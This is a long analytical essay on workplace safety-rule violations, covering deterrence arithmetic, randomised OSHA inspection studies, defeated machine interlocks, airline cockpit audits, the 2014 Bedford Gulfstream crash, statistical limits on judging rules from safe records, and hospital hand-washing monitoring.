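A miner who left out a prop because nobody paid him to set it had done a simple sum, whether or not he thought of it that way. The theory of deterrence assumes that people do such sums all the time. A person breaks a rule when

gain from breaking it > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a shortcut saves a worker effort worth $6 a shift, and his employer fines anyone caught taking it $100. If the chance of being caught is 6%, the expected fine is also $6 and he gains nothing on average by taking the shortcut, but if the chance is lower, he comes out ahead. If his supervisor notices one shortcut in a hundred, the expected fine is only $1 a shift. Over 250 shifts he gains about $1,250 on average, even after two or three fines. The employer could remove this incentive by raising the fine above $600 or by catching people more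 often, as hospitals try to do when they monitor hand washing electronically.

The calculation should also include the danger itself. Suppose the shortcut causes an accident once in 10,000 shifts, and the worker would count that accident as a loss of $100,000. The risk then costs him $10 a shift, more than the $6 he gains from the shortcut, so he should follow the rule even if nobody ever checks. But if years without harm have convinced him that the odds are one in 100,000, he counts the risk as only $1, and the shortcut looks attractive again. Years without harm and the lack of a penalty can therefore combine to lead him to break the rule.

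A company's sum is slightly different. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, writes it out for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. Let C be the cost of removing a hazard, δ the company's saving from fewer injuries, π the chance of a surprise inspection and F the fine. The company removes the hazard without waiting for an inspector if

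δ − C ≥ −F × π / (1 − π)

The formula has π/(1 − π) rather than π because an inspector who finds the hazard also makes the company remove it. A company that waits therefore saves the cost of removing it only if no inspector comes.

OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Watson puts the average fine at roughly $5,000. If a company thinks its chance of inspection is 1%, that fine makes removing a hazard worthwhile only when the net cost is about $50 or less. To justify a net cost of $1,000, the fine would have to be $99,000. Dangerous workplaces face a higher chance of inspection because OSHA targets them, but fines alone still can't explain much of the compliance we see. Compensation costs and the sense of obligation that Tyler measured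 presumably explain a good part of the rest.

Managers may also misjudge what breaking a rule costs them. Watson compared plants that OSHA had fined with similar plants that it had inspected but not fined. Plants fined less than $100 per worker later increased employment by around 5% relative to the unfined plants and were less likely to close, while those with higher fines were more likely to close. Watson suggests that managers often hadn't realised that the hazards behind the small fines were worth removing anyway. This is a working paper, and the matched plants may have differed in ways the data don't show. If Watson is right, though, some companies were losing money by breaking rules, and information might have helped them as much as a fine.

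### The foreman's sum

Enforcing a rule can be worthwhile overall but not for the person who has to do it every day. Suppose that stopping a job would cost $200 in lost output, which the foreman would have to answer for to his manager. If he lets the job go on, there is a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that would cost everyone involved a total of $5 million. That is an average loss of $500, so the job ought to stop. But the foreman would bear only a small part of the $5 million, perhaps $100,000 if he lost his job. His own average loss from letting the job go on is then $10, compared with the $200 he would have to answer for if he stopped it. He is also sure to hear about the lost output, but he will never find out which accidents he prevented.

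A stricter penalty for the worker does not change this, because the foreman decides whether to enforce it. To change it, the foreman's manager would have to stop blaming him for the lost $200, or hold him responsible for the violations he ignores, including those that cause no harm.

German accident insurers have some evidence on how often superiors tolerate disabled safeguards. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, about machines with a disabled guard or other protective device. Just over half said that a superior had known about such a case, and only 16.9% could definitely say that none had. Where a superior had known, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had disabled safeguards, against 22.9% elsewhere. They were also twice as likely to report a resulting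 accident (36.8% against 17.9%).

DGUV sees this as a sign of how much influence managers have. That is probably right, but managers also find out about disabled guards through accidents, which may explain part of the link between accidents and managers' knowledge.

### Random inspections in California

Testing whether enforcement works is difficult because inspectors tend to go where people have recently been hurt. Inspected workplaces then look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates often fall afterwards simply because one bad year is rarely followed by another. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made it possible to avoid both problems.

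Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the regulator had not chosen. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees. Each control was in the same industry and region as an inspected firm and, where there was a choice, was the closest in size. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explains that the injury counts came from workers' compensation claims because an inspection can change how carefully a company keeps its own injury log.

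Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the controls, and their injuries cost 26% less in total. If both figures are right, the average injury cost about 18% less, so the inspections may have prevented the more serious injuries in particular. The researchers followed firms for up to five years and found evidence that the improvement lasted that long. They found no significant effect on jobs, pay, sales or the firms' survival, though the estimates don't rule out a modest loss or gain in sales.

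This evidence is strong by the standards of the field, but it doesn't quite come from a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor notes this in a review with the same title as the paper, and rates the causal evidence as "moderate".

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which they did know which eligible workplaces had not been picked for inspection. OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not visit them all, a computer chose at random which to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years, which is close to the California result.

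The analysis that the team had specified in advance found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 workplaces over the inspection year and the following three. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3%, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The summary calls the 4% conservative, because within the following three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not chosen. A rough correction for this would raise the effect to between 5% and 6%. Inspections seem to reduce injuries by several percent, with 9% towards the upper end of what the lottery supports.

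Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the cut-off for OSHA's list with almost identical ones just below it, which were much less likely to be inspected. They estimate that an inspection prevented about 1.6 serious cases a year for every 100 full-time workers, mostly in manufacturing.

The firms may have improved for reasons other than fear of being caught. Levine suggests that they may have fixed what the inspector cited, learned from the visit, or become more aware of safety in general. The federal rules also give a reason to doubt that fear was the whole cause. A workplace that had just had a full inspection normally came off the target list for at least two years, so a manager who knew this could have relaxed. If the improvement lasted anyway, new equipment and better habits may have mattered more than the threat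 of another fine.

Reviews disagree about the effect of fines. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, assessed 43 studies, and the Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, says there is strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. Another systematic review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, found that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. Part of the reason for the disagreement may be that inspectors fine the firms where they find something wrong. Those firms have more to fix, so they might improve more than others even without the fine.

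All these studies also measure the effects of government inspections on companies. An inspected company can buy safety guards and repair ladders without changing the foreman's calculation about whether to break a rule. The studies are therefore much better evidence that enforcement works in general than that an individual worker compares $6 with a possible fine.

### Interlocks and how people defeat them

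If people choose to break the rule, the employer can try to remove the choice with an interlock, so that nobody has to watch the operator and the foreman has no decision to make. On a typical machine tool, a switch sits on the frame next to a sliding door, and a metal tongue on the door enters the switch when the door closes. The machine runs only while the tongue is in place, so opening the door stops it. Some doors stay locked until the moving parts have come to rest.

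Miners soon learned to open locked safety lamps, and machine operators have similarly bypassed interlocks. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, studied the German metalworking industry for the accident insurers that now belong to DGUV. They asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, how common the practice was. On average, the respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were disabled permanently or some of the time. Inspectors also completed detailed questionnaires on 202 cases of disabled devices that they had found or been told about.

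In these cases, the interlock gave operators little reason not to bypass it. Bypassing it took about 12 minutes on average. A common method was to leave a separate tongue in the switch so that the machine ran with the door open. If the bypass saved five minutes a shift, the operator would recover those 12 minutes by the third shift. In 90% of cases, he could quickly undo it, for instance before an inspection. More than half of the operators did not know what consequences they faced at work or in law, so those consequences could hardly deter them. Companies tolerated the practice in almost 60% of cases and expected it of operators in about 14%.

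The DGUV report also gives the operators' reasons. About a quarter mentioned faster work or higher output, and a similar share wanted to see what the machine was doing. Many had a fair point, since between 30% and 40% of the machines, depending on the task, offered no safe way to do the work for which somebody had defeated the device. But in more than two-thirds of cases where operators had disabled a device for a particular task, they left it disabled when the machine went back to automatic running. Needing the door open to set up the machine doesn't explain leaving the device disabled afterwards.

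Operators also rated the danger lower than inspectors and safety specialists did, at an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. The questionnaires recorded accidents on 27 of the machines, along with 13 near misses, though according to the report the defeated device wasn't always the cause.

In the newer DGUV survey, from 2020 to 2022, respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards, and most believed that things had improved over the previous decade. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier, higher one, which counted devices in metalworking rather than machines in all industries. For woodworking and metalworking together, the new estimate was 39.6%. Both surveys also rely on people's impressions, so they don't show whether the practice has become rarer.

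The kind of device seems to matter. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but otherwise interfere less with the work. People most often defeated devices when clearing faults, setting up or making repairs, because an operator then needs to see the machine move. KAN (2012), a German body that represents safety interests in technical standard-setting, notes that people also defeat devices on machines that have a safe mode for such work, often because they still can't see well enough or work fast enough. A better window or a usable slow-speed mode reduces the gain from breaking the rule. In the example of the $6 shortcut, an employer who reduces the gain to 50 cents needs to catch only one violation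 in 200.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Drivers in the United States silenced early seat-belt reminders by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it behind them. As the National Academies explain in *Buckling Up* (2004), the government responded by requiring an ignition interlock in every new car of the 1974 model year. The car would start only if the driver was seated and the belts were either latched or pulled out more than four inches. A buzzer sounded if somebody unfastened a belt during the trip.

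The public hated the interlock, and in October 1974 Congress ended the requirement. As the law stood in the U.S. Code (2009), a safety standard could not require an interlock or let a manufacturer use one to meet the standard, and a required buzzer could sound for only eight seconds. On signing the Act, President Ford described it in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) as renewing the national commitment to highway safety, and mentioned that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before. Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, but under the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts*, a standard still may not require an interlock.

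The German operators defeated their interlocks one machine at a time, but American drivers could get rid of theirs by complaining to Congress. In both cases, the interlock took away people's choice only until those who disliked it had the means to get rid of it, so their acceptance still mattered. An interlock may still be worth having, since a worker who needs 12 minutes to disable one can't do it absent-mindedly.

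### Punishment and concealment

A worker who fears a penalty can stop breaking the rule, or he can get better at hiding his violations. Suppose again that the shortcut is worth $6 and the fine is $100, but that the supervisor now catches one violation in ten. The expected fine is $10, so the worker should comply. But if he can reduce the chance of detection to 2% with effort worth $1, the shortcut costs him an average of $3 a shift, including the effort, and still gains him $6. He would still come out ahead if the fine were $200, but not if it were $300, unless he found a better way to hide the shortcut.

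Near misses are an even bigger problem, because often only the person involved knows about them. A machinist who reports that he almost lost a finger with the guard open is also admitting that he opened it. If the company punishes him, it may never hear about the next near miss, and it needs those reports to see dangers that no single worker's experience reveals.

This is hard to measure, since a well-hidden violation leaves no record, but injury records show that companies do respond to such incentives. Levine notes that after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars in the late 1980s for keeping poor injury records, the injury rates reported by America's biggest factories more than doubled. Unless the work had become much more dangerous, those factories had been recording fewer than half of their injuries. Johnson and colleagues accept that inspections could distort records in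 either direction, which is one reason they focused on injuries serious enough to keep people off work. The fines of the 1980s also show that penalties for concealment can lead companies to report more injuries.

Many organisations, particularly in aviation and health care, try to solve the problem with a "just culture". They decide in advance which conduct deserves punishment, so that people can report the rest without fear. Honest errors go unpunished, but recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, does not. Many schemes add a middle category, handled with coaching, for people who have slipped into a risky habit without seeing the danger.

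Routine violations fit this scheme badly. Nearly 90% of the German operators knew that someone had defeated a device on their machine, but only 7% felt unsafe using it. Few of them would count as reckless, because they didn't believe they were in danger. Some schemes also ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing. At Texas City, where operators routinely overfilled the tower, almost everybody would have been excused on that basis. This may be fair to the operators, but unless managers then deal with the reason for the habit, people can still break the rule without penalty.

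Somebody also has to decide which category a case belongs in. The government minister who defended the Whitehaven sentences in 1883 already distinguished carelessness from wilful acts, and the distinction favoured the mine owner. A company could reduce this problem by promising to treat a reported violation more leniently than a concealed one, and by applying the same test to any manager who knew about it. If it disciplines only the operator who jammed the switch, his colleagues will hide the next violation more carefully, and the foreman will have no more reason to object than he had before.

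## Can a needless rule be told from one that works unseen?

Tougher penalties and better interlocks are worth having only if the rule they enforce protects somebody. We can't judge that from years of breaking the rule without harm, because the same record could come from a needless rule or from one that prevents a rare accident.

Suppose one electrician always works with a partner at the foot of the lift, another always works alone, and neither ever has an accident. The first may conclude that his partner kept him safe, and the second that partners are a waste of money. Both are guessing, because neither knows what would have happened under the other arrangement. If the first man had also carried a lucky coin to every job, he would have the same evidence for the coin as for the partner.

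### The rule of three

A precaution works if accidents happen less often with it than without it. To show this, we need to compare two accident rates, and one person's experience is usually too short to estimate either. According to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, after n trials without harm, the true rate of harm may still be as high as about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance of n safe shifts in a row. If each shift carries a risk p, that chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the chance is 5% when np is about 3, or when p is about 3/n. If the risk were any higher, a run this long would happen less than 5% of the time, so we can exclude higher risks with 95% confidence.

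| Safe shifts without the precaution | Equivalent to | Highest risk they leave plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | One worker for a year | 120 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | One career | 6 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | Twenty careers | 3 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 600 careers | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A worker with 5,000 safe shifts therefore can't exclude a hazard of 6 in 10,000, although a hazard that large would cause an average of three accidents over a career of that length. To exclude a risk of one in 10,000, he would need 30,000 safe shifts, or six careers. The calculation gives only an upper limit, and the true risk may be zero. It also assumes that the shifts are alike, so twenty years of driving on quiet roads is little evidence about the danger on a motorway.

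Pooled records can show whether a rule prevents accidents if they cover both people who follow it and people who don't. The twenty workers in the earlier example, who broke a rule on every shift, could expect ten accidents over their careers. If following the rule prevents 90% of those accidents, twenty workers who always follow it can expect one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. With only one worker in each group, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 0.05, so we would probably see no accidents in either.

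But the two groups also have to be similar in other ways. Workers who follow the rule may be more careful in general, which would make the precaution look better than it is. If they follow the rule mainly on dangerous jobs, the precaution will look worse than it is.

### Violations on ordinary airline flights

Airlines have some of the best records of this kind because researchers have watched thousands of ordinary flights. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) describes their method, the line operations safety audit. A trained observer sits in a spare cockpit seat and records the dangers the crew meets, the mistakes it makes and how it handles both. Crews volunteer, the data are anonymous, and the airline does not punish anyone for what the observer sees. Some crews talk openly in front of the observer about breaking a procedure.

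In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report on about 320 flights they observed at three airlines in 1997 and 1998. They count violations as a type of error they call "intentional noncompliance". They call an error consequential if it led to another error or put the aircraft in a riskier condition, such as an unstable approach to the runway.

| What the crew did | Share of all errors | Share that were consequential |
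|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule on purpose | 54% | 2% |
| Meant to follow a procedure but slipped | 29% | 23% |
| Misheard or misstated something | 6% | 13% |
| Made a risky decision that no procedure covered | 6% | 43% |
| Lacked the knowledge or skill | 5% | 69% |

Helmreich and colleagues conclude that pilots show good judgement in choosing which rules to break, which supports the view that operators know which rules don't matter. But 320 flights are too few to show this for rules that guard against rare mistakes. These percentages work out at about one violation per flight, and only about six consequential violations in total. If a checklist catches a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 flights, pilots could probably skip it on all 320 flights without harm. Even if none of the flights crashed, that would rule out only a crash rate above about 1%.

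The later archive is much larger, with more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. James Klinect, who ran the organisation that collected it, told a safety conference in 2013 that observers had recorded at least one violation on 49% of flights. Crews averaged 2.1 unintended errors per flight when they committed no violations, 3.9 when they committed one, and 7.5 when they committed two or more. All three groups faced about the same number of outside threats, such as bad weather, so the rule-breakers don't seem to have had harder flights.

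This could mean that violations cause errors. In one example from Helmreich and colleagues, a first officer ran through the after-takeoff checklist from memory, the captain noticed but said nothing, and the first officer forgot to raise the landing gear. Or careless crews may both skip checklists and make mistakes, in which case forcing them to read the checklist would prevent only some of the mistakes.

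The way observers classify errors may also create part of the link. They can't tell what a pilot intended, so if a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, they record a single violation. Some of those crews may only have been forgetful, and counting them as rule-breakers would lead us to find more errors in that group.

Klinect also said that about 20% of violations were mismanaged, meaning that they had bad outcomes. This is ten times the 2% found at the three airlines. Counting several missed callouts as one violation may explain some of the difference, because it reduces the number of harmless violations. The mix of airlines may also matter, since even among the first three, the share of all errors that were consequential ranged from 7% to 25%. The 2% figure is therefore too uncertain to show whether pilots choose their violations well.

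Some later accounts claim too much in the other direction. *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules*, the Alberta study, treats the link between violations and errors as cause and effect. It also blames violations for the roughly 35% of flights that ended up off course, at the wrong speed or in an unstable approach, but Werfelman gives that figure for flights in general and doesn't attribute it to violations.

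The share of accidents that involve violations does not settle the matter either. NBAA (2015), an American business aviation association, reports that deliberate non-compliance was a factor in 40% of the accidents that experts had reviewed worldwide. This is lower than Klinect's figure of 49% for ordinary flights, but the difference does not show that violations make flying safer. Accident reviewers look for violations that contributed to a crash, while cockpit observers record any they see. To learn whether violations are more common on flights that end in accidents, researchers would have to count them in the same way on both kinds of flight.

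A more useful comparison would use events less serious than a crash but much more common. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or off line shortly before landing, and the crew may then have to break it off and try again. About 4% of the flights in the archive had an unstable approach, and crews broke off only 3% of those. They landed uneventfully in 87% of cases, and in the remaining 10% they landed long, short or well away from the centreline. At these rates, a pilot who continued five unstable approaches would have a 58% chance of never making such a landing. He might reasonably think the rule was too strict, even though about one in ten continued approaches across the archive ended in a bad landing. We would still need to know how often stable approaches end in bad landings, which Werfelman does not report.

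Airlines and air forces can also treat violations as a reason to examine the procedures. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, found that violations made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another at the same airline. They suspected both poor procedures and disregard for procedures. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, analysed 700 observations of US Air Force transport crews. Crews broke a rule on 40% of flights and mismanaged a violation on 10%, though this rarely reduced the safety margin. The command has since used these findings to simplify its checklists. But a rule may be important even if breaking it rarely causes trouble, as the crew of a private jet in Massachusetts showed.

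### The control check at Bedford

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream G-IV ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, after its pilots tried to abandon the take-off. The crash and the fire that followed destroyed the aircraft and killed all seven people on board, according to *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents.

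The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds an aircraft's control surfaces still so that wind doesn't damage them on the ground. Before take-off, pilots are supposed to check that the controls move freely through their full range, which would have revealed the problem at once. The NTSB found that the two pilots had not done a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs in the aircraft. AOPA's *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked* adds that they had flown together for 12 years. Gulfstream had fitted an interlock to restrict the throttles while the gust lock was on, but the jet still gained enough speed to overrun the runway.

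On most flights the check finds nothing, because the pilots have already released the lock. The Bedford crew had made 173 safe take-offs without a complete check. By the rule of three, that record alone could not exclude a risk of about one crash in 58 take-offs.

The crew's checks also became much less frequent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists the 18 take-offs, out of the last 176, before which the pilots did at least part of the check. Eight of these were among the first 14 take-offs, and only six were among the last 129. The inquiries into Challenger and Texas City lacked this kind of record, and it fits the idea that people relax as safe outcomes accumulate. But it covers only one crew, whom investigators studied because they had crashed. Something else, such as recent training, might explain why they checked more often at the start.

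The NTSB then asked the business aviation association to find out how common the habit was. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.62% of flights and none of it on 2.03%. A check counted as complete only if the crew moved every required surface fully in both directions, so some partial checks may have been nearly adequate. But the data came from operators that monitored their flights, and only about 1% of business operators did so. The others may well have been less careful.

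The crash had little effect on these figures. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the crash to 1.47% afterwards, but partial checks were about as common as before. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB published its final report, crews still failed to do the full check on 17.58% of flights. Many of them presumably knew of the crash and thought they would never forget the lock.

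NBAA does not report how the unchecked flights ended. But even if all 2,923 flights with no check landed safely, we could rule out only a crash rate above about one in 1,000, and a check like this can be worthwhile at a much lower rate. Suppose the check takes half a minute, and without it one flight in a million would crash and kill seven people. A million checks would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly 1,200 hours of flight-crew time for each life saved, which most passengers would surely think worthwhile. To rule out a danger of that size from experience alone, we would need three million safe flights without the check, about a thousand times the number of unchecked flights NBAA found.

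The argument for the control check therefore has to rest on how an aircraft works rather than on accident counts. An aircraft can't fly properly with locked controls, and moving the controls shows whether they are locked. Nobody can give a similar explanation of how a lucky coin would work. The accident at Bedford confirmed that crews sometimes forget to release the lock, though it could not show how often.

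### What a check finds

Another way to test a check is to count how often it finds something. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) describes a mine where workers filled in a card before each job to identify hazards. The managers told him the cards were working because people filled them in. He and the company then went through a month's cards, about 8,000, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about one broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

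This is strong evidence of surface compliance but weaker evidence that the cards never helped, because a worker might notice a hazard while filling in a card and deal with it without recording it. Provan also runs a safety consultancy, so he has an interest in finding processes that companies need to fix. But the managers could not point to any good the cards had done, and a card that records a broken machine seems to achieve little if the job goes ahead anyway.

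A check can find nothing because there is nothing to find or because nobody is looking properly. Provan says, for example, that inspections of forklifts before use have missed even bald tyres. A company can tell which is true by planting faults. If it secretly puts 20 worn but still safe tyres on its forklifts and the drivers report none of them, the inspection isn't working, however few real faults there are. If they report all 20, the inspection probably works, though by the same reasoning as before it could still miss about one fault in seven.

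Hospitals face a similar problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangers such as allergies and harmful drug combinations. Doctors who override an alert usually see no harm to the patient, so they may come to regard the alerts as noise. Reviewers can use the patient's records to judge whether each override was appropriate, without waiting for anyone to be injured. Suppose they review 1,000 overrides and approve of 950. That 95% approval rate doesn't by itself justify switching off all the alerts. If 600 of the overrides concerned one type of alert and all were appropriate, that type is a good candidate for removal. The other 400 then include all 50 mistakes, so one in eight of those overrides put a patient at risk.

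The reviewers' judgement does not measure harm, and they may share the doctors' mistaken beliefs about a drug. They also have to examine some alerts that doctors accepted, because an alert that doctors override nine times in ten may still be worth keeping if the tenth patient would otherwise have received a dangerous dose.

### Taking safety tasks away

The most direct test is to stop doing the task and see what happens. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes how Logan Water, which runs water services in Logan, Queensland, tried this with its main contractor, Downer, and Griffith University. In the first stage, which covered routine renewal of pipes and other equipment, the researchers concluded that safety documents had little to do with keeping workers safe. They estimated that removing duplicate processes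 could save 20% of site supervision costs and 5% of total construction costs. They also reported better workmanship and clearer communication about safety.

The second stage began in 2019 and tested five safety tasks in more complex work:

- For site inductions and the meetings before each shift, the researchers recommended removing generic content.
- They thought that work permits had their place but attracted a lot of clutter.
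- They wanted simpler safe work method statements, with reviews that concentrated on the important precautions.
- They recommended abandoning the cards on which workers assessed the risks before a job, calling them a waste of "time, attention and credibility".

Water Source says that the new approach will not compromise workers' safety, but it gives no injury figures and mentions no comparison group. Better communication and lower costs are real benefits, but they don't show whether more people got hurt.

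Injury figures might not have settled the matter anyway. People worked up to 600,000 hours a year on Logan Water's sites. At an assumed rate of one death per 50 million hours of such work, the sites could expect a death about once in 83 years, or once in 42 years if the changes doubled the risk. In either case, a trial lasting a year or two would almost certainly pass without a death. By the rule of three, 600,000 hours without a death exclude only rates above one in 200,000 hours, which is 250 times the assumed rate.

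The trial would have had a better chance of detecting an increase if it had counted injuries that were less serious. If the sites normally had six of these a year, a count of 11 or more would be suspicious, because chance alone would produce that many in only about 4% of normal years. A year's count would reach that threshold about 65% of the time if the true rate doubled, but only about 11% of the time if it rose by 20%.

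Logan Water also limited the reduced system to routine work and to contractors who had shown that they managed safety well. This was sensible, but it means that we can't fairly compare their injuries with those of other contractors. The reduced system relied heavily on the contractors' own procedures, so the project provides some evidence that a second layer of paperwork was unnecessary when a good contractor already had one, but it doesn't show that the contractors could have done without their own paperwork.

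### What would settle the question for one rule

A larger trial could make the groups comparable by using a lottery to decide which sites drop a task. Suppose that accidents happen once in 10,000 shifts at the sites that keep the task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would need about 230,000 shifts in each group, or roughly 920 workers per group for a year. If the rate did double, there would be on average 23 accidents at the sites that kept the task and 46 at those that dropped it. The 23 extra accidents might be acceptable if they only bruised fingers, but not if they killed people.

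For deadly accidents, it is better to measure the steps that lead to them, which happen more often. Suppose pilots leave the gust lock on once in 10,000 flights, and in nine of ten such cases something other than the control check alerts them. Without the check, one flight in 100,000 would start its take-off with locked controls. In as many flights as NBAA studied, we could expect crews to have left the lock on about 14 times. If flight recorders can identify these cases, we could measure the danger without waiting for a crash.

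We have to be careful when multiplying such figures, because the same person may be responsible for several steps. The Bedford crew forgot the lock and skipped the check that would have caught the mistake. The airline observations give a similar reason for caution. If crews that break rules also make more unintended errors, the pilots who skip the control check may be the ones most likely to need it. This holds whether the violations cause the errors or carelessness causes both. An average over all crews would then underestimate the danger of skipping the check.

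Some rules are easier to test. A laboratory can measure how much vibration passes through a glove without waiting twenty years to see whose hands are damaged. For the rule on working in pairs, the company could record how often a passer-by walks under the lift or the electrician needs help, and whether the second man notices in time. It could also stage an emergency to test his response. If he usually responds too late even when standing at the foot of the lift, the electricians are right that the rule doesn't protect them, and the company needs a different precaution. If he responds in time from there but not from the vehicle, the rule works, and the crews who ignore it are in more danger than they think.

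## What brings compliance back, and for how long

Even when managers know that a rule protects people, they still have to get people to follow it. The four explanations for why rules lapse point to different remedies. If safe outcomes have misled people, managers should show them the harm they don't see. If the rule is poor, managers should change the rule or the task. If people never accepted the rule, managers should give them a say in it. And if people can break it without consequence, somebody should watch for violations and penalize them.

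Hand washing in hospitals is a good test because few people doubt that the rule works. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, note that deaths from childbed fever at the Vienna General Hospital fell from 18.3% to 1.3% after Ignaz Semmelweis made staff wash their hands in 1847. Staff still break the rule many times a day, so researchers can measure changes within weeks. A nurse who skips hand washing rarely finds out whether she harmed anyone, because an infection appears later and could have come from somebody else.

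Even when a remedy works, we may not know why people had stopped following the rule. A badge that records hand washing might remind a tired nurse to wash, but it might also deter a nurse who skipped washing because they expected no penalty. We learn more about the cause from how the effect changes over time, and from what happens when the remedy ends, than from the first improvement.

### Twelve hours on a ward

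In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) followed 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals through more than 13.7 million occasions for hand washing. They estimate that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. Compliance fell more steeply when the work was more intense, and staff washed more often after longer breaks between shifts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* puts average compliance at 43% at the start of a shift and 35% at the end.

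Fatigue is a better explanation than a change in belief for why hand washing declines during a shift and recovers after time off. A nurse is unlikely to lose her belief in germs during one shift and regain it over a long weekend, but tiredness makes each wash feel like more of an effort. She may have up to 100 occasions for hand washing in a 12-hour shift, which would take 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. In interviews for *Infection prevention behaviour among hospital nursing staff*, staff blamed stress, a heavy workload and lack of time.

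Workload may have to be very heavy before it affects compliance much. In *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, which covers 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene, compliance held steady until staff faced about 30 occasions an hour, then fell.

Fatigue also can't be the main cause, because even rested staff missed more than half of the occasions when they were expected to clean their hands. Some of these misses may not have mattered, since caregivers may have touched nothing. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the system expected them to clean their hands on entering and leaving a room whenever they stayed for at least 20 seconds. But judging by these figures, eliminating fatigue would raise compliance by about eight percentage points and leave it below 50%.

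### Badges that record who washed

In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Staats, Dai and colleagues also studied what happens when a hospital can see which caregivers wash their hands. Their data covered more than 5,200 caregivers in 71 hospital units over three and a half years. The caregivers wore radio badges that recorded each time they used a soap or gel dispenser.

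Before the hospitals switched on the badges, staff used the dispensers an average of 28.4 times a day for each bed. At the launch this rose 62%, to 46. Workers without badges did not change their habits. The units also started using the badges at different times over three years. Staats and colleagues point out in a 2015 conference abstract that this helps to separate the effect of the badges from a general trend or a public campaign.

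Use of the dispensers kept rising until month 20 and then declined. After three years it was back to its first-month level, which was still far above where it had started. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years to lose the whole gain, but that assumes the decline continues at the same pace long after their data end.

After nine units stopped using the monitoring badges, hand washing there fell below its pre-monitoring level. UCLA Anderson Review reports 28.4 uses a day afterwards, compared with 35 before the study. It also gives 28.4 as the starting average for the whole sample, so one of these numbers may be wrong, but the study's abstract confirms that hand washing fell below its earlier level.

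This result is hard to explain if people simply weigh up penalties. If the badges had only added a chance of getting caught, removing them should have returned compliance to its original level. Dai suggested a reason in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Fear of punishment may have replaced the caregivers' own motives while the badges were in use, an effect psychologists call crowding out, leaving them with neither once the badges were removed. This would fit Tyler and Blader's emphasis on a sense of obligation, but Dai also said that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

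There are other possible reasons. The nine units were not a random sample, and hospitals may have stopped using the badges where managers were already losing interest in hand hygiene. Staff may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that the hospital no longer cared.

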